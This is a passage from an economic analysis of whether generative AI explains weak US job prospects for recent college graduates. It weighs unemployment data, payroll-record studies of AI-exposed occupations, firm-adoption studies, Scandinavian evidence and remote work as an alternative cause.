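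Unemployment among recent graduates fell in 2026, but underemployment did not improve. In the first quarter, out of every 100 recent graduates in the labor force, about 94 had jobs and about 55 had jobs that typically require a degree. In the third quarter, 95 had jobs, but slightly fewer than 55 had jobs that typically require a degree. On balance, the additional jobs were ones that don't require a degree. These differences are well within sampling error, but they provide no evidence that employers were hiring more graduates for degree-level jobs.

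### What Cook could have seen

The New York Fed's fourth-quarter figures were probably public when Cook spoke on 24 February. The bank usually publishes them in February, and *Young Graduates Face the Grimmest Job Market in Years*, Ember's March article in the *New York Times*, reported that graduate unemployment had "soared to 5.6 percent at the end of last year". If the figures were not yet out, the latest rate would have been 5.3 percent, for the third quarter of 2025. Fed staff can also calculate the rate from CPS data, so Cook did not have to wait for the New York Fed to publish it.

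Her sentence is true with either set of figures, since Ember describes the rate as up sharply over three years. It sounds more alarming with the newer figures, which showed a jump of 0.4 points in a quarter and the highest underemployment since 2020. The older figures showed that the rate had fallen during 2025.

### The reversal came before ChatGPT

Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than workers overall, even though they were younger and less experienced. Olson subtracted the rate for all workers from the rate for recent graduates and took a 12-month average of the difference. In 2010 the average was about −2.7 percentage points. It rose above zero in February 2019, has stayed there since, and reached a record 1.4 points by early 2026.

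AllSides' *Young US College Graduates Face Tougher Job Market Than Average* dates the start of the trend slightly earlier, to mid-2018, and notes that graduates' unemployment had exceeded the national rate in every month since the start of 2021. If Olson's average for February 2019 covers the preceding 12 months, its midpoint is in late summer 2018, close to AllSides' date. The pandemic then disrupted both unemployment rates for a time.

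Generative AI cannot have caused the reversal, whatever the exact month it began. Few firms used AI at first, even after ChatGPT's release. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 3.7 percent of firms reported using it in September 2023, when the gap had already been widening for more than two years. The survey may miss employees who used chatbots without telling anyone, but such use is unlikely to have changed hiring much.

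In the 1990s, graduates aged 22 to 27 found jobs much faster than their peers without degrees, but their job-finding rate has declined steadily since. In the Cleveland Fed's *Young college graduates are losing one of their biggest advantages* (2025), Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak attribute graduates' currently high unemployment mainly to this decline.

AI could still have contributed to the later increase despite the early start. A gap of zero has no special significance, and Cook was talking about the last few years. A slow decline with older causes could have continued while AI added to it, but showing this would require evidence that the gap had started to widen faster than before. On Olson's figures, graduates lost ground at about 0.3 points a year between 2010 and 2019 and at 0.2 points a year from 2019 to 2026. The first period began in a deep recession, which had hit construction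 and manufacturing hardest and so made graduates look unusually secure. An average over seven years could also hide a faster pace after 2022. Still, the gap shows no obvious sign of a new cause.

In Miami, Cook offered the explanation that youth unemployment is more cyclical than the national rate. The recession figures make this less clear for recent graduates, whose advantage over the average worker was greatest in 2010, at the worst of the downturn. One might therefore expect an ordinary weakening of the economy to hurt them less than other workers, but this one has hurt them more. The current weakness differs in that there are few layoffs and little hiring, which is harder on people who do not yet have a job.

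### Choosing a comparison group

Several economists object to comparing new graduates with all workers. In an interview described in the Upjohn Institute's *How is the job market for new college grads?* (2026), labor economist Brad Hershbein said of the attention paid to the gap between the two groups, "I find that misleading." Most workers are older and more experienced, so the gap reflects both the value of a degree and the disadvantage of being new to the job market.

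Young people without degrees are closer in age to recent graduates, and their unemployment rate was still higher in early 2026, at 7.2 percent against 5.6 percent for the graduates. Unemployment has risen in both groups over the last three years, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026*. The institute, a Washington think tank, infers that AI is probably not driving the weakness, because young workers without degrees are considerably less likely to be in occupations exposed to AI.

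The inference is reasonable but depends on the unemployment rate being a good measure of how young people without degrees are doing. Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?* found that labor-force participation in this group fell by 2.6 percentage points between 2006 and 2025, compared with 0.8 points among young graduates. Some of the graduates' lost advantage may therefore reflect non-graduates who gave up looking for work and are no longer counted as unemployed.

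There is also some evidence that the job market has worsened specifically for graduates. Kelly Education's *A new batch of college graduates faces an increasingly shaky job market* reports that unemployment among workers with at least a bachelor's degree rose from 2.3 to 2.9 percent in the year to January 2026, while it fell among workers with no college experience. AI reducing demand for office work could produce this pattern, but so could a slump in hiring by technology, consulting and government employers.

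### The summer of 2026

In September 2026, Fairlie and Wu (2026), two economists at the University of California, Los Angeles, published the first estimates for that year's graduating class in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*. They used individual CPS records for June, July and August because graduates' unemployment is almost 2 percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, as a whole class starts looking for work. They also thought that 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to show.

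Their group is narrower than the New York Fed's. It covers people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree is a bachelor's and who are no longer in school, so neither Chang nor Kline would belong to it. They compared 2026 with each of the four previous summers because nobody agrees on when AI use became widespread and because the pandemic makes earlier years a poor baseline.

The unemployment rate for recent college graduates was 7.3 percent in the summer of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). It had been 6.3 percent in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and 7.8 percent in 2024. In 2026 it rose in June and started to fall in July, as usual. Larry Fink, the chief executive of the investment firm BlackRock, had worried that the class of 2026 might face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years", but the summer rate was lower than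 the 2024 figure.

A steady unemployment rate could hide an AI effect if the rest of the labor market had improved, so Fairlie and Wu also used difference-in-differences to compare new graduates with two other groups. These were graduates aged 30 to 49, who are established in their careers, and young people without a college degree, who do different work. If AI were mainly replacing new graduates' tasks, their unemployment should have risen relative to both groups, but it did not rise significantly relative to either.

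Both comparisons may underestimate AI's effect because AI could also raise unemployment in the comparison groups. It may affect experienced graduates too, and young non-graduates may face more competition when graduates take jobs below their level.

Fairlie and Wu then also counted as unemployed everyone outside the labor force who said they wanted a job, a group they call the "sidelined unemployed". The official rate generally requires an active search in the previous four weeks, so it leaves out graduates who have given up looking or are busy moving to another city. The wider rate was almost 2 percentage points higher than the official one, but it did not increase significantly in 2026 either. It is therefore unlikely that the official rate failed to rise significantly only because discouraged graduates had stopped searching.

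Finally, they found some evidence that unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations where remote work is more available, but reported no such relationship with AI exposure. The result fits a New York Fed study that attributes 64 percent of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work. The effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate, because AI can help with much of the work that people can do from home on a computer.

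The sample is small enough to hide a real effect. Fairlie and Wu's group makes up perhaps 2 percent of the labor force, which would put about 1,000 of its members in the survey each month and 3,000 in a summer. At an unemployment rate of 7.3 percent, the standard error for one summer is then

√(0.073 × 0.927 ÷ 3,000) ≈ 0.0047, or about half a percentage point.

Subtracting the earlier summers and the change in a comparison group raises the standard error to roughly 0.6 or 0.7 points, and it is higher still because some of the same people answer in June, July and August. An effect has to be about 2.8 times the standard error to have an 80 percent chance of being detected at the usual 5 percent significance level. On this rough calculation, Fairlie and Wu could easily have missed an effect of 1 point and could have reliably detected only an effect of about 2 points, which is as large as the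 whole rise in the New York Fed's rate between March 2019 and March 2026.

The baseline also limits how well the result can test Cook's claim, because three of the four comparison summers came after ChatGPT's release. If AI had already raised graduate unemployment by 2024, comparing 2026 with those years would show only the additional effect. Fairlie and Wu say they are describing recent patterns, and they make no strong claim about cause. Their evidence is much stronger against the forecasts of a sudden surge in 2026 than against a small effect that built up over several years.

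### Why the unemployment rate cannot settle the question

An unemployment rate combines how often people lose or leave jobs with how quickly the unemployed find new ones. If nobody entered or left the labor force, the rate would settle at

unemployment rate = s ÷ (s + f)

where s is the share of workers who become unemployed each month and f is the job-finding rate. With s at 1 percent and f at 25 percent, unemployment is 3.8 percent. If the job-finding rate drops to 17 percent, unemployment rises to 5.6 percent without a single extra layoff. If instead s rises to 1.5 percent and job-finding stays the same, unemployment is 5.7 percent. The two cases are nearly indistinguishable in the New York Fed's series, although one is a hiring freeze and the other a wave of dismissals. Either could happen with or without AI.

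The rate also covers graduates in every kind of work, including nurses and teachers, so severe job losses in a few occupations would barely raise it. About 85 percent of young graduates are in occupations where employment has grown strongly in recent years, according to the Economic Policy Institute. If AI eliminated a tenth of the jobs in the occupations that employ the other 15 percent, 1.5 percent of young graduates would lose their jobs. If two-thirds of them found other work, graduate unemployment would rise by half a percentage point.

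Graduates who found other work might be counted as underemployed instead, but underemployment seems to vary widely by major. VnExpress' *US's computer science grads face 5th-highest unemployment rate* reports that computer engineering graduates had an unemployment rate of 7.8 percent in the New York Fed's data for 2024. Yet fewer than 20 percent of those with jobs were underemployed, compared with about 42 percent of all recent graduates. Computing graduates seem either to get the jobs they trained for or to keep looking. Only anthropology had a higher unemployment rate, at 7.9 percent, so high unemployment in a major need not be related to coding tools.

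Comparisons of unemployment by occupation have so far given little support to an AI effect. In a policy brief, SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reported that unemployment was rising among workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, but no faster than in the least exposed. It nonetheless judged that the tough market for recent graduates "may be partly due to AI". The method also leaves out some of the graduates Cook was discussing. The CPS classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked has no occupation and no exposure score. If AI mainly stops employers from hiring beginners, many of those affected will be missing from the comparison.

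Payroll records avoid that problem by counting the young people employed in each occupation. Stanford researchers who used these records found weaker employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI, even though the unemployment data show no clear AI effect. TechSpot points out that both findings can be true if young people who miss out on these jobs find other work, or if fewer of them look for these jobs.

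## Young workers in jobs exposed to AI

The best-known evidence that AI is making it harder for young people to find work comes from the payroll records of millions of Americans. By the time Cook spoke, three Stanford economists had found in those records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to the least exposed jobs at the same firms. By August 2026, the overall gap between more and less exposed jobs had widened, but the evidence from comparisons within firms had become much weaker. Most other US studies also find that firms are hiring fewer beginners for exposed jobs, though they differ on the size of the shortfall and how much of it AI caused.

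### The payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) tracks employment by age and occupation using records from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms that employ over 25 million people, about one in six US workers. The first results were published in August 2025. The November revision, with data through September, was the current version when Cook spoke.

The ADP sample covered full-time workers aged 18 to 70. It included only firms with ADP records for every month since January 2021, because a new client joining ADP would otherwise have looked like a burst of hiring. The sample had between 3.5 million and 5 million workers a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25. The CPS, by comparison, reached at most 51,000 employed people of all ages in a month.

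ADP has a job title for about 70 percent of the workers in its system, and its researchers match each of more than 7,000 titles to an official occupation code. Brynjolfsson and colleagues excluded workers without a title. They then ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure score, one of the two measures that Crane and Soto compared, and split them into quintiles. Health aides are in the least exposed quintile, production supervisors in the middle one, and marketing and sales managers in the fourth. Software developers and customer service representatives are among the most exposed.

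They also divided workers into six age groups, from 22–25 to 50 and over. In the most exposed occupations, employment of the youngest group fell by 6 percent between late 2022 and September 2025, while employment of older workers grew by 6 to 9 percent. Employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 20 percent. Employment of health aides grew faster among young workers than among older ones.

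These figures count young people who have jobs, with or without degrees, rather than those looking for work, so they do not measure what Cook described.

### Comparing jobs within a firm

Exposed jobs might have shrunk simply because the firms that offer them had a few bad years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared more and less exposed jobs inside the same firm. For each age group separately, they estimated an equation that amounts to

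log E[y(f,q,t)] = α(f,q) + β(f,t) + γ(q,t)

where y(f,q,t) is the number of workers of that age whom firm f employs in exposure quintile q in month t, and E stands for the expected value. The other terms are as follows:

- α(f,q) is a constant for each firm and quintile. It allows for the fact that a hospital always employs more aides than programmers.
- β(f,t) takes a separate value for every firm in every month. It captures anything that changes the firm's employment of that age group by the same proportion in all quintiles, such as a lost customer or a costlier loan.
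- γ(q,t) is the average change in quintile q since October 2022, compared with the change in the least exposed quintile. It is zero for the least exposed quintile and for October 2022.

The researchers used a Poisson regression because many firms have no young workers in at least one exposure quintile, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. For workers aged 22 to 25, γ for the most exposed quintile was −0.15 in the November version, a fall of 15 log points. The estimates for older age groups were much smaller and statistically insignificant.

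The firm-by-month term, β, accounts for a slump across a whole firm, but not one that affects only some of its jobs. Crane and Soto's industry control has the same weakness. The sample also left out firms with fewer than ten workers of the relevant age in any month, so the estimate provides little evidence about small employers.

### What a 16 percent relative decline means

Suppose a firm had 100 young workers in its least exposed jobs and 100 in its most exposed jobs in October 2022. Three years later, it has 110 in the least exposed jobs. If the most exposed jobs had kept pace, it would have 110 there as well. A relative decline of 16 percent means that it has 16 percent fewer than that:

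110 × (1 − 0.16) ≈ 92

If a firm with 100 young workers in its most exposed jobs and 100 in its least exposed jobs goes to 92 and 110, the most exposed group has shrunk by 16 percent relative to the least exposed. The number of young workers in the most exposed jobs has fallen by only 8 percent, and the firm's total has risen from 200 to 202. If the least exposed jobs had grown by 20 percent instead, the same relative decline would leave about 101 workers in the most exposed jobs, one more than before.

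Even as a relative decline, 16 percent seems slightly too high. A change of −15 log points is a fall of 14 percent, since e^−0.15 is 0.86. The 16 percent figure corresponds to e^0.15, or 1.16, which gives the growth the exposed group would need to catch up. The August 2025 version has the same discrepancy, with 12 log points in the text and 13 percent in the abstract. The difference is small compared with the other uncertainties in the estimate.

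### Automation, pay and robustness

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also asked whether the way people use AI in an occupation matters. Anthropic had sorted several million conversations with Claude by task and by the kind of help the user wanted. It counted a conversation as automating if the user handed over the whole task or did little more than pass error messages back to Claude, and as augmenting if the user worked on the task with Claude, learned something or asked it to check finished work. In slides from January 2026, Brynjolfsson and colleagues gave software, accounting and clerical work as examples of occupations with much automation, and management, nursing and repair work as examples with much augmentation.

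Employment of young workers fell in the occupations with the most automation and grew in those with the most augmentation. The contrast is less clear than this suggests, because occupations in the two lowest augmentation quintiles hardly appear in Claude's data, so a low augmentation score often means only that few people use Claude for that work.

The 2026 version uses a better test that considers automation, augmentation and total use together. Occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation had about 10 percent weaker employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds and about 4 percent weaker growth among 26- to 30-year-olds, with smaller effects at older ages. Augmentation had no reliable relationship with young workers' employment, but workers in their forties did slightly better in occupations with more of it. This is roughly what we would expect if AI replaced beginners'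 tasks and helped experienced staff. However, the scores describe what people use Claude for, and someone who asks about a nursing task may be a student or a patient rather than a nurse.

Pay showed no comparable gap, as salaries in more and less exposed jobs followed similar trends at every age. Salaries may adjust slowly, or AI may raise the value of some workers' skills while lowering that of others. Many of the most exposed jobs are well paid and include bonuses and shares, but ADP's figures cover only base salary. Average pay could also hide a fall in starting salaries if firms hire fewer beginners, since the remaining young staff would be more senior. In the 2026 version, Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at new hires separately and found no clear relationship between exposure and young workers' starting pay.

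Excluding technology firms or all computer occupations did not eliminate the employment gap, so it was not limited to coders. The gap also appeared in jobs that can be done from home and jobs that cannot, and in occupations with many graduates and with few. The November version also stated that exposure had not meaningfully predicted young workers' employment before language models came into wide use. The 2026 version withdraws that claim and reports some diverging trends before ChatGPT, which matter for the dispute over interest rates and timing.

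### The August 2026 revision

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the data to June 2026. They also improved how they link ADP's occupation codes to exposure scores, and filled in missing occupations from the same worker's records in other months.

The headline figure is now a 19 percent shortfall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in this age group fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed quintiles and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. The exposed group is therefore at 0.89 ÷ 1.10, or 81 percent, of where it would be if it had kept pace. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. The 19 percent is not an update of the earlier 16 percent, because it involves no regression and no comparison within firms.

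The table below compares the estimates for this age group. The within-firm figures are relative to the least exposed quintile, and all use the original study's sample rules.

| Measure | Data to July 2025 | Data to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shortfall of the two most exposed quintiles | 15% | 19% |
| Within firms, most exposed quintile | −11.7 log points (p = 0.02) | −5.3 log points (p = 0.26) |
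| Within firms, fourth quintile | −10.5 log points (p = 0.02) | −12.8 log points (p = 0.02) |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if there were no true difference. The within-firm estimate for the most exposed quintile, the source of the 16 percent figure known when Cook spoke, has shrunk by more than half since the first version and could now easily be due to chance. With looser rules that include more firms, the estimate is −6.8 log points and statistically significant, but still much smaller than the original.

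The order of the estimates also fits poorly with AI as the cause. The most exposed quintile should then have the largest decline, but within firms the fourth quintile's decline is now about twice as large. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute much of the instability to changes in how they processed the data, which probably moved some occupations between quintiles. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) concede in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, that it "raises legitimate questions" about how much of the pattern AI caused.

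In a comparison across all firms with records since 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation reduced the gap to 9 points. In the sample that starts in 2021, the same adjustment reduced the gap from 19 points to 6, and it was no longer statistically significant.

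It is unclear which estimate is closer to AI's effect. The smaller one is closer if something else hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic. But AI may be good at precisely what people learn at college, in which case controlling for education removes part of the effect. The two explanations are hard to separate with this data, because graduates make up no more than 35 percent of any occupation in the least exposed quintile.

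The revision is clearer about how the gap arose. Fewer young workers left exposed jobs after 2022 than before, and departures fell at least as much there as in the least exposed jobs, but hiring fell by more. This pattern fits Cook's observation that layoffs were still low. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at these firms fell only 2 percent, because growth in less exposed jobs offset most of the loss.

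Brynjolfsson's team now updates the main results every month on a public dashboard. In June, it covered 4.6 million workers in more than 730 occupations, according to Fortune (2026). Brynjolfsson told the magazine, "Whatever it is, it's not going away."

### Beyond ADP's clients

Compared with US employers as a whole, ADP's client base overrepresents large firms, manufacturers and wholesalers, and underrepresents shops, restaurants and hotels. It includes few firms with under ten employees. If young people are instead finding AI-exposed jobs at start-ups, ADP's records would miss those jobs while still showing the ones lost elsewhere.

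Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked their results against the American Community Survey (ACS), a large annual household survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI fell behind their employment in the least exposed fifth by 13 percentage points in the ADP data, but by 2 points in the ACS. The ACS gap is within the margin of error.

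The ADP and ACS results are similar in professional services, information and finance, where the gap between the most and least exposed jobs is 23 points in ADP and 21 in the ACS. They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the most exposed jobs did 7 points worse than the least exposed in ADP but 25 points better in the ACS.

Professional, information and finance workers make up 34 percent of the ADP sample but 22 percent of workers nationally. This difference explains little of the disagreement. Giving each sector its national weight, while keeping ADP's gap within each sector, shrinks the average gap only from about 13 points to 11. So either ADP's clients differ from other employers in the same sector, or one of the sources is wrong. The Census Bureau changed its population estimates for 2024, which makes the ACS totals hard to compare over time. A simple count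 of ACS respondents gives a gap of 5 points instead of 2, which is still much less than ADP's 13.

Government payroll data provide some support for this pattern. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), a Census Bureau study by Tucker found that early-career hiring fell in AI-exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release, though some of the trends may have begun earlier.

The Dallas Fed found a smaller effect in the Current Population Survey. In *Young workers' employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, published in January 2026, Atkinson and Yamco sorted occupations into three groups by the same exposure score and used 12-month averages to reduce noise. For workers aged 20 to 24, the employment share of the most exposed group fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. Employment in the other groups, including exposed workers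 aged 25 to 55, held steady or rose.

Atkinson and Yamco traced the decline mainly to young people coming straight from outside the labor force, many of whom would be leaving education. The share of these entrants who found an exposed job within their first month had dropped by more than 3 percentage points since November 2023. Young people already in exposed jobs had not become more likely to lose them and fall into unemployment, and unemployed people from exposed jobs had not become less likely than others to find work.

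Workers aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labor force. Even if the entire 0.9-point decline had turned into unemployment, it would have raised the national rate by only about 0.1 points (0.9 × 0.09). The rate for that age group would have risen by nearly a full point, enough to matter for Cook's claim about graduates. But some of those who missed out on jobs probably took other work or stayed out of the labor force. Atkinson and Yamco also warn that education or something else related to exposure could explain the pattern.

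A second Dallas Fed study, by Davis, examined pay and found that older, more experienced workers were faring well, as Munis (2026) reported in *Gen Zers are paying the price for lack of experience*. According to The Dallas Express, pay in computer systems design had risen by 16.7 percent, although simple automation should have lowered both pay and employment. Davis suggests that AI replaces the codified knowledge people learn from textbooks and makes the tacit knowledge that comes with experience more valuable. Among occupations where experienced workers earn little more than beginners, those more exposed to AI had weaker wage growth.

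Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the same distinction in their 2026 version. They found that young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the relationship was not significant once they controlled for education. The idea is plausible and would explain why experience protects workers, but the evidence for it is thin so far.

### Exposure and actual use

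All these studies classify occupations by their exposure to AI, and their results could depend on which exposure scores they use. Crane and Soto found that the scores often disagree. In a review of the research, Brookings notes that several clerical occupations score high on exposure but low on current use of AI. The Canaries results are fairly robust to the choice of score. On five other measures, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quintile fell by 10 to 13 percent after November 2022, while it grew in the least exposed quintiles.

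Exposure scores are assigned by occupation, so an accountant at a firm that bans chatbots has the same score as one at a firm that uses them all day. Exposed occupations also have more graduates, higher pay and more remote work, so anything that hurt office jobs after 2022 would look like an effect of exposure. Agreement among several scores does not rule out these other causes, because most of the scores single out similar kinds of office work.

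Brynjolfsson and colleagues cannot identify which firms use AI because ADP's records are anonymous, so they compared states instead, using Anthropic's figures on Claude use relative to the size of each state's labor force. The decline for young workers in the most exposed quintile was sharpest, at about 19 percent, in the states where Claude use was highest, and smallest where it was lowest. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but states with heavy Claude use are also likely to have many technology firms, which cut hiring for other reasons too.

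### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Harvard economists Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) came closer to measuring actual use in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* by identifying the firms that had adopted AI. Their study, first released in August 2025 and last revised in May 2026, combined LinkedIn résumés with nearly 200 million job postings from 281,111 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for someone to build generative AI into its own work. To find these postings, they searched for keywords such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then had a language model pick out the genuine cases. By March 2025, 10,433 firms qualified, less than 4 percent of the firms but with 16 percent of the jobs.

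Junior employment at the adopters and at the other firms followed parallel paths from 2015 to 2022. From the first quarter of 2023, it fell at the adopters relative to the others, and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters. Senior employment at the adopters showed no break in trend. Hosseini and Lichtinger found much the same result when they compared junior with senior staff inside each firm, which removes shocks that affect both equally. Among junior staff at adopters, employment in highly exposed occupations fell by about 7 percent relative to the least exposed.

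As in the ADP data, the decline came from reduced hiring. Junior staff at adopting firms became somewhat less likely to leave, and promotions rose slightly, but both changes were much smaller than the drop in hiring.

Most of the eventual adopters had not yet advertised for an AI specialist when their junior employment began to fall, which makes it harder to attribute the fall to AI. Only about 30 firms a month posted their first such job before 2023, compared with roughly 400 a month in 2024. Some adopters may have been using AI before they advertised, but adopters are also larger than other firms and more often in technology or professional services, so they may have cut junior hiring for other reasons.

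A second test addresses this by measuring time from each firm's own first posting. Junior employment showed no significant difference in the eight quarters before that date. It began to fall about two quarters afterwards and was 8 percent lower after eight quarters. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison, but the two results are not fully consistent. If junior employment had started to fall before most firms adopted AI, the second test should show some of that fall before the first posting.

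Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for tasks they expected AI to take over soon. They have no direct evidence for this, but it would explain why the decline came so quickly after ChatGPT, when the technology was still weak. They also tested whether junior jobs at firms that adopted AI were more sensitive to interest rates, and found no sign that they were.

Even if AI caused the whole decline at adopters, it would account for only a small part of the national problem. Adopters have more senior staff than other firms, so they probably employ about an eighth of the junior workers in the sample. Losing 9 percent of those jobs would remove about 1 percent of all junior jobs in the sample. The true figure could be higher, because the method misses firms whose staff use chatbots without a specialist's help, or lower, if other firms hired the people adopters turned away.

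### Denmark and Sweden

The main contrary evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers can link surveys of AI use to official records of each person's work and pay. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found in the first version of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* that chatbots saved workers an average of 3 percent of their time. They found no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out effects larger than 1 percent.

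Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) changed the paper's title and emphasis in the latest version, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, from March. They report that most employers in exposed occupations have adopted chatbot initiatives and that workers have taken on new tasks such as overseeing AI. They still find no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, although they now rule out only effects larger than 2 percent. Some workers who adopted chatbots have moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings.

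Danish employers adopted AI widely and reorganized work without any visible loss of pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard also found no effect in early-career jobs. These findings count against the idea that AI adoption inevitably leaves fewer jobs for young workers, but they conflict less with the US studies than they seem to. A firm can decide not to hire a beginner without changing the earnings or hours of its existing staff. The Danish results also extend only to about the end of 2024, and the ADP gap has grown considerably since then.

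According to ProMarket, Magnus Lodefalk and colleagues looked directly at hiring in Sweden and found little evidence that AI had reduced the total number of jobs, but concluded that it had slowed hiring of the youngest workers, especially in exposed occupations where many young women work. Both results could hold if established workers were unaffected while newcomers had fewer openings.

### Are employers giving entry-level tasks to AI?

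In her sentence about graduates, Cook referred to employers "deploying AI" for tasks that entry-level workers used to do. In a survey that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, 46 percent of US respondents used language models at work by mid-2025. Brookings cites a Census Bureau survey in which fewer than a fifth of firms used AI in any capacity. Both figures can be right, partly because large firms employ many people. Neither shows whether AI is doing work that firms would otherwise have given to beginners.

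Employers' statements are a poor guide to AI's effect on young workers. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite an April 2024 survey in which 78 percent of 804 hiring managers expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. But in ADP's records, young workers became less likely to leave their jobs. Brookings points out that chief executives have a reason to exaggerate AI's role, because presenting a hiring freeze as a sign of efficiency sounds better than admitting they hired too many people after the pandemic. Hosseini and Lichtinger also quote a recruiter who said that marketing agencies had "all but stopped requesting entry-level staff" because AI now did that work well. This is the kind of change Cook described, but it is one person's account of one industry.

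In records of what people ask Claude to do, Hosseini and Lichtinger found that users tend to hand over the whole task when it is typical of junior occupations and to work alongside Claude when it is typical of senior ones. These records show which work AI is taking on, but not whether a junior employee used to do it.

The most direct evidence comes from job postings. Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model list the tasks in a sample of postings, then compared those from before ChatGPT with those from 2023 to early April 2025. Tasks that AI can do became less common in junior postings at firms that adopted AI than at other firms. Growth in a task's share of junior postings was about 4 percentage points lower for each standard deviation of exposure, and the difference between the least and most exposed tasks was about 15 to 17 points. There was no such decline in senior postings, and the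 pattern held within the same occupation at the same firm.

Some employers therefore seem to have stopped asking beginners for work that AI can do, as Cook said. However, the estimate for junior postings is based on 923 firms and is significant only at the 10 percent level. The postings also don't show whether AI now does that work or the firm passed it to a senior colleague or a contractor.

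## Other explanations for weak entry-level hiring

Several things besides AI changed for young office workers after 2020. Their colleagues started working from home, the Fed raised interest rates faster than it had in four decades, technology firms stopped expanding, and employers of every kind cut back on hiring. Among the alternatives to AI as an explanation, remote work has the most evidence. Higher interest rates fit the fall in job postings in 2022, but not the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI, which was still widening in mid-2026. No single explanation, including AI, fits the timing of the hiring slowdown as well as the ages and occupations affected.

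### Remote work

*Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel 2026) attributes 64 percent of the recent rise in unemployment among young college graduates to remote work. The reasoning is that new graduates learn much of their job from the people who sit near them, so when those people work from home, training takes longer and experienced hires look like better value. The unemployment rate for graduates under 29 rose from 3.1 percent in 2017–2019 to 3.7 percent in 2022–2025, while the rate for more experienced graduates fell from 1.9 to 1.8 percent.

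That piece, a New York Fed blog post from June 2026, is based on Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais's *The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (2023, revised June 2026). Most of the paper is about software engineers at one large online retailer. Colleagues there review each other's code before it goes live, and their written comments show how much feedback each engineer gets. Before the pandemic, engineers whose teams sat together in one building received about 24 percent more comments than those whose teams were split between two buildings ten minutes' walk apart. Most of that advantage disappeared when the offices closed in 2020, and young and newly hired engineers lost the most. Senior engineers who had sat with their teams wrote more code from home, presumably because they spent less time mentoring.

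The share of the retailer's newly hired engineers who were under 29 also fell, from more than half before the offices closed to less than a third while everyone was remote. It rose back above half after the offices reopened. For jobs on scattered teams, though, the retailer kept hiring older people even after reopening, which is hard to explain by the state of the economy.

To see whether other employers behaved similarly, Emanuel and colleagues turned to the CPS. They sorted graduates' occupations by whether people can do the work from home, which puts software engineering and marketing on one side and mechanical engineering and nursing on the other. They then compared 2017–2019 with 2022–2024, using a triple difference, which subtracts one difference-in-differences estimate from another:

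effect = (change for young − change for older graduates, in remotable jobs) − (the same in non-remotable jobs)

In remotable jobs, unemployment rose by 0.88 percentage points among young graduates and fell by 0.11 points among older ones, so the age gap widened by about 1 point. After subtracting the change in non-remotable jobs and adjusting for age, occupation and year, they put the effect at 0.65 points. About 61 percent of young graduates are in remotable jobs, so the effect on all young graduates is

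0.61 × 0.65 ≈ 0.40 points,

which is 64 percent of the 0.63-point rise between the two periods.

The 64 percent figure is highly uncertain. The 0.65-point estimate has a p-value of 0.029, which implies a margin of error of almost 0.6 points, so remote work could account for anything from about 6 percent of the rise to more than all of it. The rise is also small. An effect of 0.4 points would be only a fifth of the 2-point increase in the New York Fed's own series between March 2019 and March 2026, though the groups and periods differ.

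Like other comparisons of unemployment by occupation, this one leaves out graduates who have never worked, and it counts a graduate whose last job was in a café as a non-remotable worker. The training argument is about these graduates, so if that argument is right, the estimate is probably too low.

One reader of the blog post objected that experienced people want remote jobs and leave few for beginners. Emanuel and her co-authors reply that people seldom change occupation, and that the share of the labor force in remotable occupations has hardly changed. Their reply does not address competition within an occupation. An experienced engineer in Ohio can now take a job in Seattle that might once have gone to a local beginner. Remote work would still be the cause in that case, but because employers have more applicants to choose from rather than because training is harder.

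The timing favors remote work over AI as an explanation. The age gap in remotable jobs opened during the pandemic, before generative AI had spread. The gap remains when Emanuel and colleagues control for each occupation's AI exposure and let exposure affect young and older workers differently. But their data end in 2024, and they accept that AI may matter more as its use grows. Remote work doesn't fully fit the timing either, because recent graduates' unemployment rate had already passed the average worker's in early 2019, a year before offices closed.

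### Separating remote work from AI

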